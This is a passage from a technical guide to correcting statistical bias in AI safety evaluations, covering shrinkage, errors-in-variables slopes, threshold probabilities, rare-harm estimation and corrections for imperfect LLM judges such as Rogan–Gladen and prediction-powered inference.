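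Suppose a fifth of a large collection of subgroups have 200 prompts each and an average true flagged rate of 40%, while the rest have ten prompts each and an average of 10%. Among subgroups of the same size, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true slope is 0.50, the uncorrected slope is 0.35, the slope on the shrunken rates is 0.46, and the classical estimator gives 0.50. The slope on the shrunken rates is too low because shrinkage treats the small subgroups' true rates as if they had the whole collection's standard deviation of 13 points. It therefore keeps 66% of each small subgroup's distance from the overall mean, and much of that distance is noise.

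Chen, Gu and Kwon prove that a more flexible shrinkage method can't do better than the classical estimator without stronger assumptions. If the tester assumes only that the noise is normal, has known variance and is unrelated to the outcome, every well-behaved estimator of the slope converges to the classical one in large samples.

With stronger assumptions, shrinkage can be more precise. Xie (2025), in *Automatic Inference for Value-Added Regressions*, recommends regressing on shrunken estimates and proves that the usual standard errors are then valid in large samples, as if the true values were known. The main proof assumes precision independence, meaning that neither the noise variance nor the number of measurements is related to the true value. In simulations that met this condition, with 50 units and ten measurements of each, regressing on shrunken estimates gave a slope with less than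 half the mean squared error of a method equivalent to the classical correction. Its 95% intervals covered the true slope 92% of the time, compared with 88% for that method and 28% with no correction. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether precision independence is plausible.

### How much the difference matters

Chen, Gu and Kwon tested both methods on simulated data modelled on 10,058 US census tracts. They started from published estimates of each tract's mobility, meaning how likely Black children from poor families there are to reach a high income. The estimates are noisier for tracts with few such families, and those tracts also tend to have higher mobility. In the simulations, the outcome depended on a tract's true mobility and, in most settings, also on its noise level.

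The classical estimator had the smaller mean squared error in almost every setting. In one setting, the outcome rose by 0.2 for each standard deviation of mobility and by only 0.05 for each standard deviation of the logarithm of the noise, and the random error had a standard deviation of 1. Even with this weak dependence on noise, the shrinkage method's mean squared error was about 78 times that of the classical estimator, so its typical error was nearly nine times as large.

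That ratio would be much smaller with fewer tracts. With 10,058, sampling error is so low that even a small bias accounts for most of the error. If the two methods have similar sampling error, the same bias would give a ratio of about 1.8 with 100 units and less than 1.1 with eight. For a developer with eight subgroups, the small number of subgroups would therefore cause more error than the choice between these methods.

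Their two applications to real data gave mixed results. The first used 4,615 US patent examiners and asked whether lenient examiners grant patents that later receive more citations. With leniency measured by the change in the number of claims during examination, the estimates were:

| Method | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.92 | 0.78 |
| Shrunken leniency | 5.71 | 1.11 |
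| Classical correction | 4.31 | 2.20 |

The shrinkage estimate is a third larger than the classical one and appears twice as precise. Examiners with noisier leniency measures also had fewer citations, which suggests that the conditions for shrinkage did not hold. But the difference between the two slopes is smaller than the classical standard error, so it is only weak evidence that the shrinkage estimate is wrong. When leniency was measured by the change in words per claim, the two methods gave nearly equal estimates, −3.95 and −3.90. They also gave similar results when the outcome was whether firms that buy patents to sue over them acquired and litigated a patent, which the noise level did not predict.

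The second application tested whether teachers in a low-income country earn higher salaries if they raise test scores by more. The methods gave similar results and supported the original finding that more effective teachers earn more in private schools but not in public ones. The amount of shrinkage did not seem strongly related to the teachers' true effects.

### Why precision independence is doubtful in safety tests

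Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers, have good reason to write more prompts on topics where they expect to find harm. The number of prompts in a subgroup would then be related to its true flagged rate. If red-teamers used past incidents to choose topics, the number would also be related to the outcome. This is an inference from how they are likely to work, and the relation could also be negative, since they may find only a few usable prompts for a dangerous but obscure topic.

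The second pattern is worse for the shrunken rates themselves. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studies it in the same census data, where the noisiest tracts tend to have the highest mobility. Ordinary shrinkage moves those tracts the furthest, towards a mean that is too low for them. For a few of the 15 measures of mobility, choosing the tracts with the highest shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing those with the highest raw estimates. In a safety test, shrinkage would make small high-risk categories look safer than they are and could move them down the ranking.

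To address this, Chen lets the mean and spread of the true values vary with the noise level, so that each estimate moves towards the mean for units with similar noise. In simulations, this achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error on every measure, while ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% on some. Estimating how the mean varies with noise requires many units, so a tester with eight subgroups could use at most two target means, one for large subgroups and one for small ones.

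Flagged rates also give a mathematical reason to doubt precision independence. The sampling variance of a rate is $X(1-X)/n$, so it depends on the true rate even when every subgroup has the same number of prompts. With 25 prompts, the variance at a rate of 50% is more than five times the variance at 5%. In the running example, this barely changes the slope, which is 0.51 if each flagged rate shrinks by its own estimated reliability and 0.50 if all eight use the common value.

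Estimated variances cause more trouble in very small subgroups. If the judge flags none of ten responses, the estimated sampling variance is zero, so the formula does not shrink the flagged rate. In an example with yes-or-no measurements, Xie uses a single common weight, which is equivalent to the classical correction.

A tester can check for the problem by seeing whether a subgroup's number of prompts predicts its flagged rate or incident rate. The estimated standard errors are unsuitable for this check because their formula includes the flagged rate, so they will be related to it even if sample size is not.

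### Using some prompts to correct for noise in the others

The classical estimator needs the average sampling variance, and the binomial formula understates it when a test contains near-duplicates. The tester can avoid that calculation by randomly splitting each subgroup's prompts into two parts with flagged rates $W_1$ and $W_2$. Both rates contain the same $X$, but their sampling errors are independent, so in a large collection of subgroups

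$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,W_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(W_1,W_2)} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \beta.$$

Economists call $W_2$ an instrument for $W_1$, because $W_2$ is related to the true rate but not to the noise in $W_1$. The method does not need precision independence or true harm labels, because it estimates the slope on the rate at which the judge flags responses. Near-duplicates must go into the same part, or the two parts would share sampling error.

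Splitting the prompts wastes some of the data, because the numerator uses only one part. The tester could swap the parts and average the two slopes, but a better method treats every prompt as a separate observation, with its flag (0 or 1) as the noisy predictor and the flagged rate of the other prompts in its subgroup as the instrument. Chen, Gu and Kwon cite a proof that this gives the same number as a classical correction applied to the individual observations, so standard software for instrumental variables can compute it. Because each prompt counts equally, large subgroups get more weight in the slope.

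The rates should stay in percentage points. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) studies split samples for traits such as political knowledge, which have no natural unit, so researchers usually rescale the scores to have a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, noise attenuates the uncorrected slope by a factor of $\sqrt\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, but an instrument still corrects by the full $\lambda$, which makes the slope too large. If the tester in the running example split each subgroup in half, each half would have a reliability of about 0.56, and rescaling would make the corrected slope about a third too large. Multiplying that slope by the square root of the correlation between the halves removes the excess.

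They also criticize a popular way of allowing for uncertainty: drawing a random plausible value for each unit, running the regression, and averaging the slopes over many draws. The random draws put noise back into the predictor. In the running example, drawing each subgroup's $X$ from its range of plausible values would lower the corrected slope from 0.50 to about 0.36, the same as the uncorrected slope.

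### Which subgroups exceed a threshold

Safety decisions often depend on whether a rate exceeds a threshold. *AILuminate* grades a model in each hazard category by comparing its share of violating responses with that of a reference system. A share at least three times the reference is graded "Poor", and one 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference is graded "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a share of at most 0.1%. Even with a perfect judge, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent responses with no violations. According to the benchmark's documentation, the error band for a result can span several grades.

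Suppose the developer in the running example wants to act on every subgroup whose true flagged rate is above 30%. Two of the raw rates exceed that threshold, but only one of the shrunken rates does. The beta-binomial model from the previous section gives each subgroup a probability of exceeding it:

| Subgroup | Flagged rate | Shrunken rate | Chance that $X$ is above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20% | 20.0% | 8% |
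| F | 24% | 22.9% | 16% |
| G | 32% | 28.6% | 41% |
| H | 48% | 40.2% | 89% |

The probabilities, including the small ones for A to D, add up to about 1.6, which is the expected number of subgroups above the threshold. Counting raw rates tends to give too many subgroups above a high threshold because noise spreads the rates out, while counting shrunken rates gives too few. If the true rates were normal with the running example's mean and standard deviation, 5.2% of them would be above 40%, compared with 8.4% of the raw rates and 2.8% of the shrunken rates.

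The same probabilities are useful when the predictor is whether a subgroup's true rate exceeds the threshold. If the developer wants to know how many more incidents occur in subgroups above 30% than in those below, the predictor for G should be 0.41, its probability of being above 30%, rather than 0 or 1. This is regression calibration applied to a yes-or-no quantity. It requires a correct model for the distribution of true rates, and an incident rate that depends only on which side of the threshold a subgroup is on.

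Chen, Gu and Kwon prove that this is extremely hard without such a model. Their theorem covers regressions on any function of the true value that is not analytic, which roughly means not perfectly smooth. A threshold function is not analytic because it jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose many true rates are just above 30% in one collection of subgroups and just below 30% in another. The noisy measured rates would look almost the same in both collections, although the share of subgroups truly above the 30% threshold would be very different.

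The worst-case error for a question about a risk threshold falls more slowly than any power of the number of units. Reducing that error by a factor of $k$ can therefore require a number of units that grows exponentially with $k$, whereas for an average the number grows in proportion to $k^2$.

In simulations with 10,058 tracts, a method that made few assumptions about the distribution was right on average, but its estimates varied widely. Classifying each tract by whether its shrunken estimate exceeded the threshold produced substantial bias, even though the shrinkage used the correct distribution. The theorem describes the worst case, and a well-chosen model may do much better, but the data can do little to confirm that the model is well chosen.

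Testing more prompts directly reduces the noise in each subgroup's flagged rate. The number needed depends on how far the subgroup's true rate is from the threshold. For example, a subgroup with a true rate of 34% needs about 560 prompts before the expected gap between its flagged rate and a 30% threshold is two standard errors.

### What a limited number of tries can reveal

For yes-or-no results there is an exact limit on what the data can show. Suppose every unit has its own rate $p$ and the tester observes $t$ independent tries for each. The units could be prompts with $t$ responses each, or subgroups with $t$ prompts each. The chance of exactly $s$ flags in a unit is

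$$\binom{t}{s}p^s(1-p)^{t-s}.$$

When multiplied out, this expression contains no power of $p$ above $p^t$, so its average over all units depends only on the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^t$, which are the first $t$ moments of the distribution of rates. Two distributions that share those moments produce the same data, however many units the tester adds. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use this fact to show how accurately anyone can recover such a distribution.

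One response per prompt gives an estimate of only the mean risk across prompts, so a one-try harm rate cannot determine the many-try rate. Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and 10% of responses are harmful. Over ten tries, the average chance of at least one harmful response could be anything from 10%, if one prompt in ten always produces harm, to 65%, if every prompt has the same 10% risk.

Collecting a second response to each prompt narrows the range considerably. If every prompt had the same risk, 1% of prompts would produce harm both times, and if one in ten always produced it, 10% would. If the tester found 2%, the ten-try figure would have to be between 45% and 61%, apart from sampling error. It would be 45% if half the prompts had a 20% chance of harm and the other half had none, and 61% if about one prompt in 82 always produced harm and the rest had a chance of roughly 9%.

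With more responses per prompt, the tester can estimate more moments. If a prompt has $y$ harmful responses out of $t$, averaging $\binom{y}{k}/\binom{t}{k}$ over the prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the $k$th moment. For each prompt, this fraction is the share of sets of $k$ of its responses in which every response is harmful.

Assuming a shape for the distribution of rates across prompts can fill in the missing moments. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution and uses ten samples per question to fit a model that predicts the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. In the example with 2% of prompts harmful both times, a beta distribution would give a 50% average chance of at least one harmful response in ten tries. That is a reasonable guess, but two responses per prompt are too few to tell whether it is more accurate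 than 45% or 61%.

Tian and colleagues measure the error in an estimated distribution by how far its rates would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. With $t$ tries per unit, every method has an expected error above $1/(4t)$ for some distributions, even with unlimited units. This bound is 25 percentage points for one try, 2.5 for ten and 1 for 25. Their own method matches the estimated moments and achieves an error proportional to $1/t$, but the number of units it needs grows exponentially with $t$.

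Vinayak, Kong and colleagues show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely is just as accurate and still works when $t$ is larger. They note that many distributions may fit the counts equally well. In the running example, we could learn a good deal about the distribution of rates from 25 prompts per subgroup if there were thousands of subgroups, so the main obstacle is having only eight.

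The limit remains when a judge scores the severity of each response instead of flagging it. Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for quantiles in *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling*. Applied to safety tests, it means that with only a few responses per prompt, the data alone cannot determine the average 90th percentile of severity across prompts.

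### Very rare harm

Real models can have many prompts with small but nonzero risks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe when they gave one response per request, choosing the most likely next word at every step. Each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

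The automatic judge's false alarms also accumulate over repeated tries, but they probably explain little of this. For another model, Olmo 3 7B, the judge flagged only 18% of prompts. If the judge's false alarm rate is the same for all models and prompts, it can be at most about one in 50,000, which is too low to explain most of the harm it found in Llama and Qwen.

Angell and colleagues avoid collecting 10,000 responses per prompt by altering a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They then weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the altered one. This can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, fewer than counting harmful responses alone would need, because it also uses the probabilities that the two models assign to each response. The method requires access to the model's weights.

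A developer with risk estimates for individual prompts can also estimate how risky the worst prompt in deployment is likely to be. If a share $q$ of prompts have a risk above some threshold, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn prompts include at least one of them is $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q$ = 1% and 100 prompts, that is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated this chance from 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests, and their estimates closely matched the results for the other 70%. They split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts, and the match is little evidence that the estimates would hold for requests on new topics.

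## Correcting for a judge that errs equally in every subgroup

The corrections so far estimate the rate at which a judge flags responses. Converting this to the rate at which the model does harm also requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The calculation is simplest when both are the same in every subgroup. Unequal error rates need a different method.

### What the judge does to a harm rate

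Write $\theta$ for a subgroup's true harm rate, $Se$ for the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ for its specificity. Harmful responses make up a share $\theta$ of the total, and the judge flags a fraction $Se$ of them. Harmless responses make up the other $1-\theta$, and the judge flags a fraction $1-Sp$ of those. Adding the two gives $X$, the rate at which the judge would flag responses in the subgroup's whole population:

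$$X = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta) = (1-Sp) + J\theta, \qquad J = Se + Sp - 1.$$

$J$ is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information about harm.

Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Then $J$ is 0.75 and $X = 5\% + 0.75\,\theta$. The flagged rate would be 5% in a subgroup with no harmful responses and 80% in one where every response was harmful.

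Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge's misses and false alarms cancel when the true harm rate is $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$. For this judge, that rate is 20%. If 40 of 200 responses are harmful, the judge misses 8 of them and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so it still flags 40. The running example's average of 20% therefore needs no correction, although 16 of the 200 labels are wrong. The judge's flag rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

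This crossing point is easy to overlook. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 200 responses. The judge missed 13 of 112 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged one of 88 safe ones, and the paper concludes that its harm rates are mild underestimates for every training method. By the formula, that is true only of methods with a true harm rate above about 9%. The 9% figure is itself uncertain because it depends on a single false alarm. If the real false alarm rate were 6%, which one in 88 doesn't rule out, the crossing point would be about 34%. The paper's claim that the judge's errors compress the gap between methods is better supported.

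Classical error averages zero at every true value. The judge's error averages $0.05 - 0.25\,\theta$, so its rate is on average 5 points too high when there is no harm, correct when the true rate is 20%, and 5 points too low when it is 40%. This error moves every rate a quarter of the way towards 20%. More prompts do not reduce it, because they only measure $X$ more precisely.

The constant $1-Sp$ drops out of a difference between two subgroups:

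$$X_H - X_A = J(\theta_H - \theta_A).$$

So the judge multiplies every gap between subgroups by 0.75. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, derive the same result for classifiers in drug discovery and warn about tests that try to rule out a large difference. To show that two subgroups' true rates differ by less than 10 points, a developer has to show that their flagged rates differ by less than 7.5. Ratios shrink more, especially when harm is rare. True rates of 2% and 10% become flagged rates of 6.5% and 12.5%, which turns a fivefold difference into less than a twofold one.

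When the flagged rate is a predictor, the compression makes slopes too steep. An extra point of true harm adds only 0.75 points to $X$, so the earlier corrected slope of 0.50 incidents per 10,000 conversations for each point of $X$ becomes 0.38 for each point of true harm. The uncorrected slope of 0.36 is close to this only because sampling noise happened to flatten it by about as much as the judge's errors steepened it.

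### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the formula for $\theta$, and using the measured flagged rate $W$ in place of $X$, gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{W + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the running example, the estimator subtracts 5 percentage points from each flagged rate and divides the result by 0.75. The last column of the table shows the same formula applied to the shrunken rates.

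| Subgroup | Flagged rate | Corrected | Shrunken, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | −1.3% | 4.6% |
| B | 8% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| C | 12% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| D | 12% | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| E | 20% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| F | 24% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| G | 32% | 36.0% | 31.5% |
| H | 48% | 57.3% | 46.9% |

The average stays at 20%, while the gap between H and A grows from 44 points to 59. The gap's standard error grows in the same proportion, from 10.7 points to 14.3, so the correction does not strengthen the evidence that the two subgroups differ.

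The correction can change low rates a lot in relative terms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a language model that judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, which again puts the crossing point at 20%. Raw rates of around 20% moved by less than one percentage point. The formula reduces a raw rate of 5%, the lowest in the study, to 2.1%.

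Subgroup A's corrected rate is negative because the judge flagged 4% of its responses, less than the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative estimate means the flagged rate is incompatible with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In a large test, that would be a reason to doubt the specificity, but with 25 prompts it could easily happen by chance. If A were completely harmless, about 64% of tests this size would produce at most one flag, and therefore a negative estimate.

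Replacing negative estimates with zero biases the results upward. Over many tests of a harmless subgroup, the estimates would then average 2.3% instead of zero. A tester who plans to average or compare the corrected rates should therefore keep the negative ones. To describe A alone, an upper limit is more useful. Only one flag in 25 would be unlikely if the flagged rate were above about 18%, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 17%.

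The tester can shrink the flagged rates first and correct them afterwards, because $\theta$ is a linear function of $X$ and so its expected value is the corrected expected value of $X$. This gives A a believable rate of 4.6% and reduces the gap between H and A to 42 points. That is close to the raw gap of 44 only because shrinking multiplies the gap by the reliability, 0.72, and correcting divides it by the judge's $J$, 0.75, which is nearly the same number. With ten times as many prompts and the same flagged rates, the reliability would be about 0.97 and the final gap 57 points.

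Correcting without shrinking can make the estimate for a small subgroup worse. Suppose a subgroup's true harm rate is 10% and its flagged rate averages 12.5%, a bias of 2.5 points. With 25 prompts, the flagged rate's typical error, including this bias, is 7.1 points. The correction removes the bias but amplifies the noise, so the typical error rises to 8.8 points. With this judge and 25 prompts, the raw flagged rate is closer to the truth for any true rate between about 2% and 55%. With 250 prompts, that range narrows to between 12% and 30%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that an epidemiologist warned of this in 2003.

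The correction also moves thresholds. If a developer wants to act on subgroups where more than 30% of responses are truly harmful, the matching threshold for $X$ is 27.5%. Under the earlier beta-binomial model, the chance that G is above the threshold rises from 41% to just over one half.

### Weak judges and small sets of gold labels

If the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly, the variance of the corrected rate is

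$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{W(1-W)}{n\,J^2}.$$

With a $J$ of 0.75, the corrected rate needs 1.8 times as many prompts as the raw rate for the same standard error. This multiple rises quickly as $J$ falls. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with the majority of human labels on 596 responses. The precision (the share of flags that are right) and sensitivity it reports, together with the judges' accuracy, imply that about 270 of the responses were harmful. The specificities and values of $J$ below follow from these figures.

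| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | $J$ | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 0.52 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 0.16 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 0.05 | about 350 |

The last three judges are small general-purpose language models, so the table is weak evidence of what the best current judges can do. It does show why accuracy is a poor guide. Qwen2.5-3B agreed with people on 57% of the responses, but a judge that passed every response would have agreed on 55%.

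In practice sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If they come from $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless gold-labelled responses, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{W(1-W)}{n} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right].$$

When harm is rare, the last term can account for most of the variance. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey of pregnant women and girls in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of that variance came from uncertainty in the specificity, which they took from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people.

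Smaller labelled sets can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the items that language models recommend exist in a shop's or site's catalogue. For films, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, so it could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and the paper reports the raw rates as its main results.

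Suppose reviewers in the running example label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses. For H alone, the standard error rises only from 13.3 to 13.7 points, because the noise from its 25 prompts is much larger than the noise from the labels. But an error in $J$ scales every gap between subgroups by the same factor, and adding subgroups doesn't average it out. The 95% interval for $J$ runs from 0.66 to 0.84, so the gap between H and A could be anywhere from 52 to 67 points before allowing for sampling noise in the flagged rates.

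The best mix of gold labels depends on what is being estimated. For an overall rate near 20% with this judge, a rule derived by Lee and colleagues gives two harmless labels for every harmful one. For gaps between subgroups, only $J$ matters, and the best ratio is about 1.8 harmful labels for each harmless one. Nobody knows which responses are harmful before labelling them, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each. Checking only the responses the judge flagged is not enough, because that would measure the judge's precision but reveal none of the harmful responses it missed.

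Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that even when the judge's errors vary across subgroups, pooled error rates still give an estimate of the overall rate with little bias, provided the gold labels are a simple random sample of the target population. This result does not extend to estimates for separate subgroups.

### Regression calibration with one table for all subgroups

A flag looks like a noisy measurement of harm, so regression calibration seems to apply. The tester would use gold labels from a random sample of the whole test to estimate how often flagged and passed responses are truly harmful, then replace each of the judge's labels with the matching probability.

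In the running example, 32 of the 40 flagged responses and 8 of the 160 passed responses would be harmful, so a flag would count as 0.80 and a pass as 0.05. This gives the right overall average, 20%, but H's rate becomes 0.48 × 0.80 + 0.52 × 0.05 = 41%, and A's becomes 8%. The judge's errors had already reduced the gap between H and A from 59 points to 44, and the calibration reduces it further, to 33.

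The mistake is to treat the probability that a flagged response is harmful as a property of the judge. By Bayes' rule it is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{Se\,\theta}{Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)},$$

which depends on the subgroup's own harm rate. With this judge it is 46% in a subgroup with a true rate of 5%, and 91% at a true rate of 40%. The pooled 80% is too high for the safer subgroups and too low for the dangerous ones.

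More generally, pooled calibration multiplies each true gap by

$$R^2 = \frac{J^2\,\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}{\bar X(1-\bar X)},$$

where the bars denote averages over the whole test. $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones, and here it is 0.56.

This is the same mistake as leaving language out of the calibration model in the earlier example, except that the omitted variable is now the subgroup itself. A correct version has a separate pair of probabilities for each subgroup, so it needs gold labels in each. (A tester who knows $Se$ and $Sp$ could instead calculate the probabilities from Bayes' rule, but that requires $\theta$ for each subgroup, which the tester would have to get from the Rogan–Gladen estimate.) In a test of 200 responses, reviewers might as well label them all and not use the judge.

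### A direct comparison of the two corrections

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested both corrections on 9,999 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The judge was the language model GPT-4o-mini, with an average $J$ of about 0.41. Their calibration method predicts the human vote from the judge's continuous score, whereas Rogan–Gladen needs a yes-or-no label, so they converted the score to a label using the best of five cut-offs.

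Calibration's typical error was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for Rogan–Gladen, and its confidence intervals were about a ninth as wide. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the difference to Rogan–Gladen dividing by a small $J$, which amplifies every error in the inputs, and reducing a score to yes or no, which throws away information.

They then changed the mix of gold labels. In the test data, the first response won 51% of the time. When it won only 30% of the time in the gold set, calibration underestimated the true rate by 14 points, and when it won 70% of the time, calibration overestimated the rate by the same amount. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points throughout. When the gold set and test data had matching win rates in this second experiment, the typical errors were 0.9 points for calibration and 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

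The result with mismatched rates is the relevant one for comparing subgroups, because a pooled gold set cannot match every subgroup's harm rate if those rates differ. In the running example, the average is 20%, while the corrected rates range from about zero to 57%.

The problem gets worse when harm is rare. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) shows that the bias of a calibration estimator grows in proportion to the change in the base rate, and grows faster when the base rate is far from 50%. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the bias is 36% of the change if the gold set's harm rate is 50%, and 61% if it is 10%. Chatbot Arena was therefore a fairly easy test, because its rates were near 50%.

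A tester who still wants to use a pooled calibration can check it first. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting about 50 to 200 gold labels in each new setting, which could be a subgroup, and testing whether the average prediction matches the average label. In H, the pooled table predicts 41%, but the corrected rate is 57%. With 50 labels, this 16-point difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the check would probably detect it. The tester could then use those labels to help fit a separate calibration for H.

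### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use gold labels is to measure how much the judge overstates harm on average and subtract that from its flagged rate. With $m$ gold-labelled responses, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = W - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(F_j - Y_j),$$

where $F_j$ is 1 if the judge flags response $j$, and $Y_j$ is 1 if the response is truly harmful. The method is called prediction-powered inference, or PPI, and it works for any judge without a model of its errors. The gold labels have to be a random sample from the population whose rate the tester wants.

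A refinement called PPI++ starts from the gold labels instead:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar Y + w\,(W - \bar F),$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\bar F$ are the harm rate and the flagged rate in the gold set. The weight $w$ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. If the judge has labelled many more responses than people have, the best weight is close to the difference between the two calibration probabilities, 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 in the running example.

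*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest possible variance. The table applies the paper's formulas to the judge in the running example. It gives each method's variance relative to that of an average of the gold labels alone, assuming the judge can label an unlimited number of responses from the same population.

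| True harm rate | Gold labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.99 | 1.18 | 0.67 |

At a harm rate of 5%, a tester with a random sample of gold labels would get a better estimate by averaging them and ignoring the judge than by using them for a Rogan–Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for the correction to do better than the average. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, it cannot do better at any harm rate unless $J$ is at least 0.71. They tried seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the general condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

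In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 60%. On Chatbot Arena they compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using between 414 and 494 human votes for each pair and treating a tenth of the votes as gold labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

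| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |
| PPI | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | 27–30 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. Even with the better methods, the judges, whose $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, seem to have added nothing, since the textbook formula gives an interval of 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone.

All of this assumes that the gold labels and the judged responses come from the same population. A tester who takes one pooled gold set and applies it to separate subgroups breaks that assumption, with the following results in the running example:

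| Method with pooled gold labels | H | A | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI | 48% | 4% | 44 |
| PPI++ or regression calibration | 41% | 8% | 33 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 57% | −1% | 59 |

PPI subtracts the same amount from every subgroup. That amount is zero here, so PPI leaves the compressed gap unchanged. PPI++ has nearly the same weight as regression calibration and shrinks the gap further. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the gold set. PPI and pooled calibration were biased whenever the two rates differed, but Rogan–Gladen was not. PPI's bias is $1-J$ times the difference in rates, or 10 points at the extremes of their simulation.

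Rogan–Gladen avoids this bias because the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on what share of the responses is harmful. This also lets all subgroups share the same gold labels. Suppose reviewers label 200 responses spread evenly over the eight subgroups, and the judge labels thousands in each. For a subgroup with a true rate of 20%, PPI++ would use only that subgroup's 25 gold labels and have a standard error of about 5.3 points. Rogan–Gladen would use all 200 and have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The ranking of the methods therefore reverses, with Rogan–Gladen ahead of PPI++, when a test has many subgroups and the judge errs equally in all of them.

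The same reasoning applies to successive versions of a model. PPI++ needs new gold labels for each version, as Fiedler points out, because its correction depends on that version's own responses. A Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse the judge's old sensitivity and specificity estimates, as long as the new version's responses are no easier or harder to judge.

### A judge that flags nothing

No correction works if the judge's flags are unrelated to the problem. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a customer-service agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, so its cases are service defects, such as phantom items in the cart, rather than harmful answers. An automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects.

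When the judge flags nothing, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen estimator is $Sp - 1$, so the corrected defect rate is zero if the specificity ($Sp$) is 100% and negative otherwise. PPI would at least have given a positive estimate, because its correction comes from the human labels.

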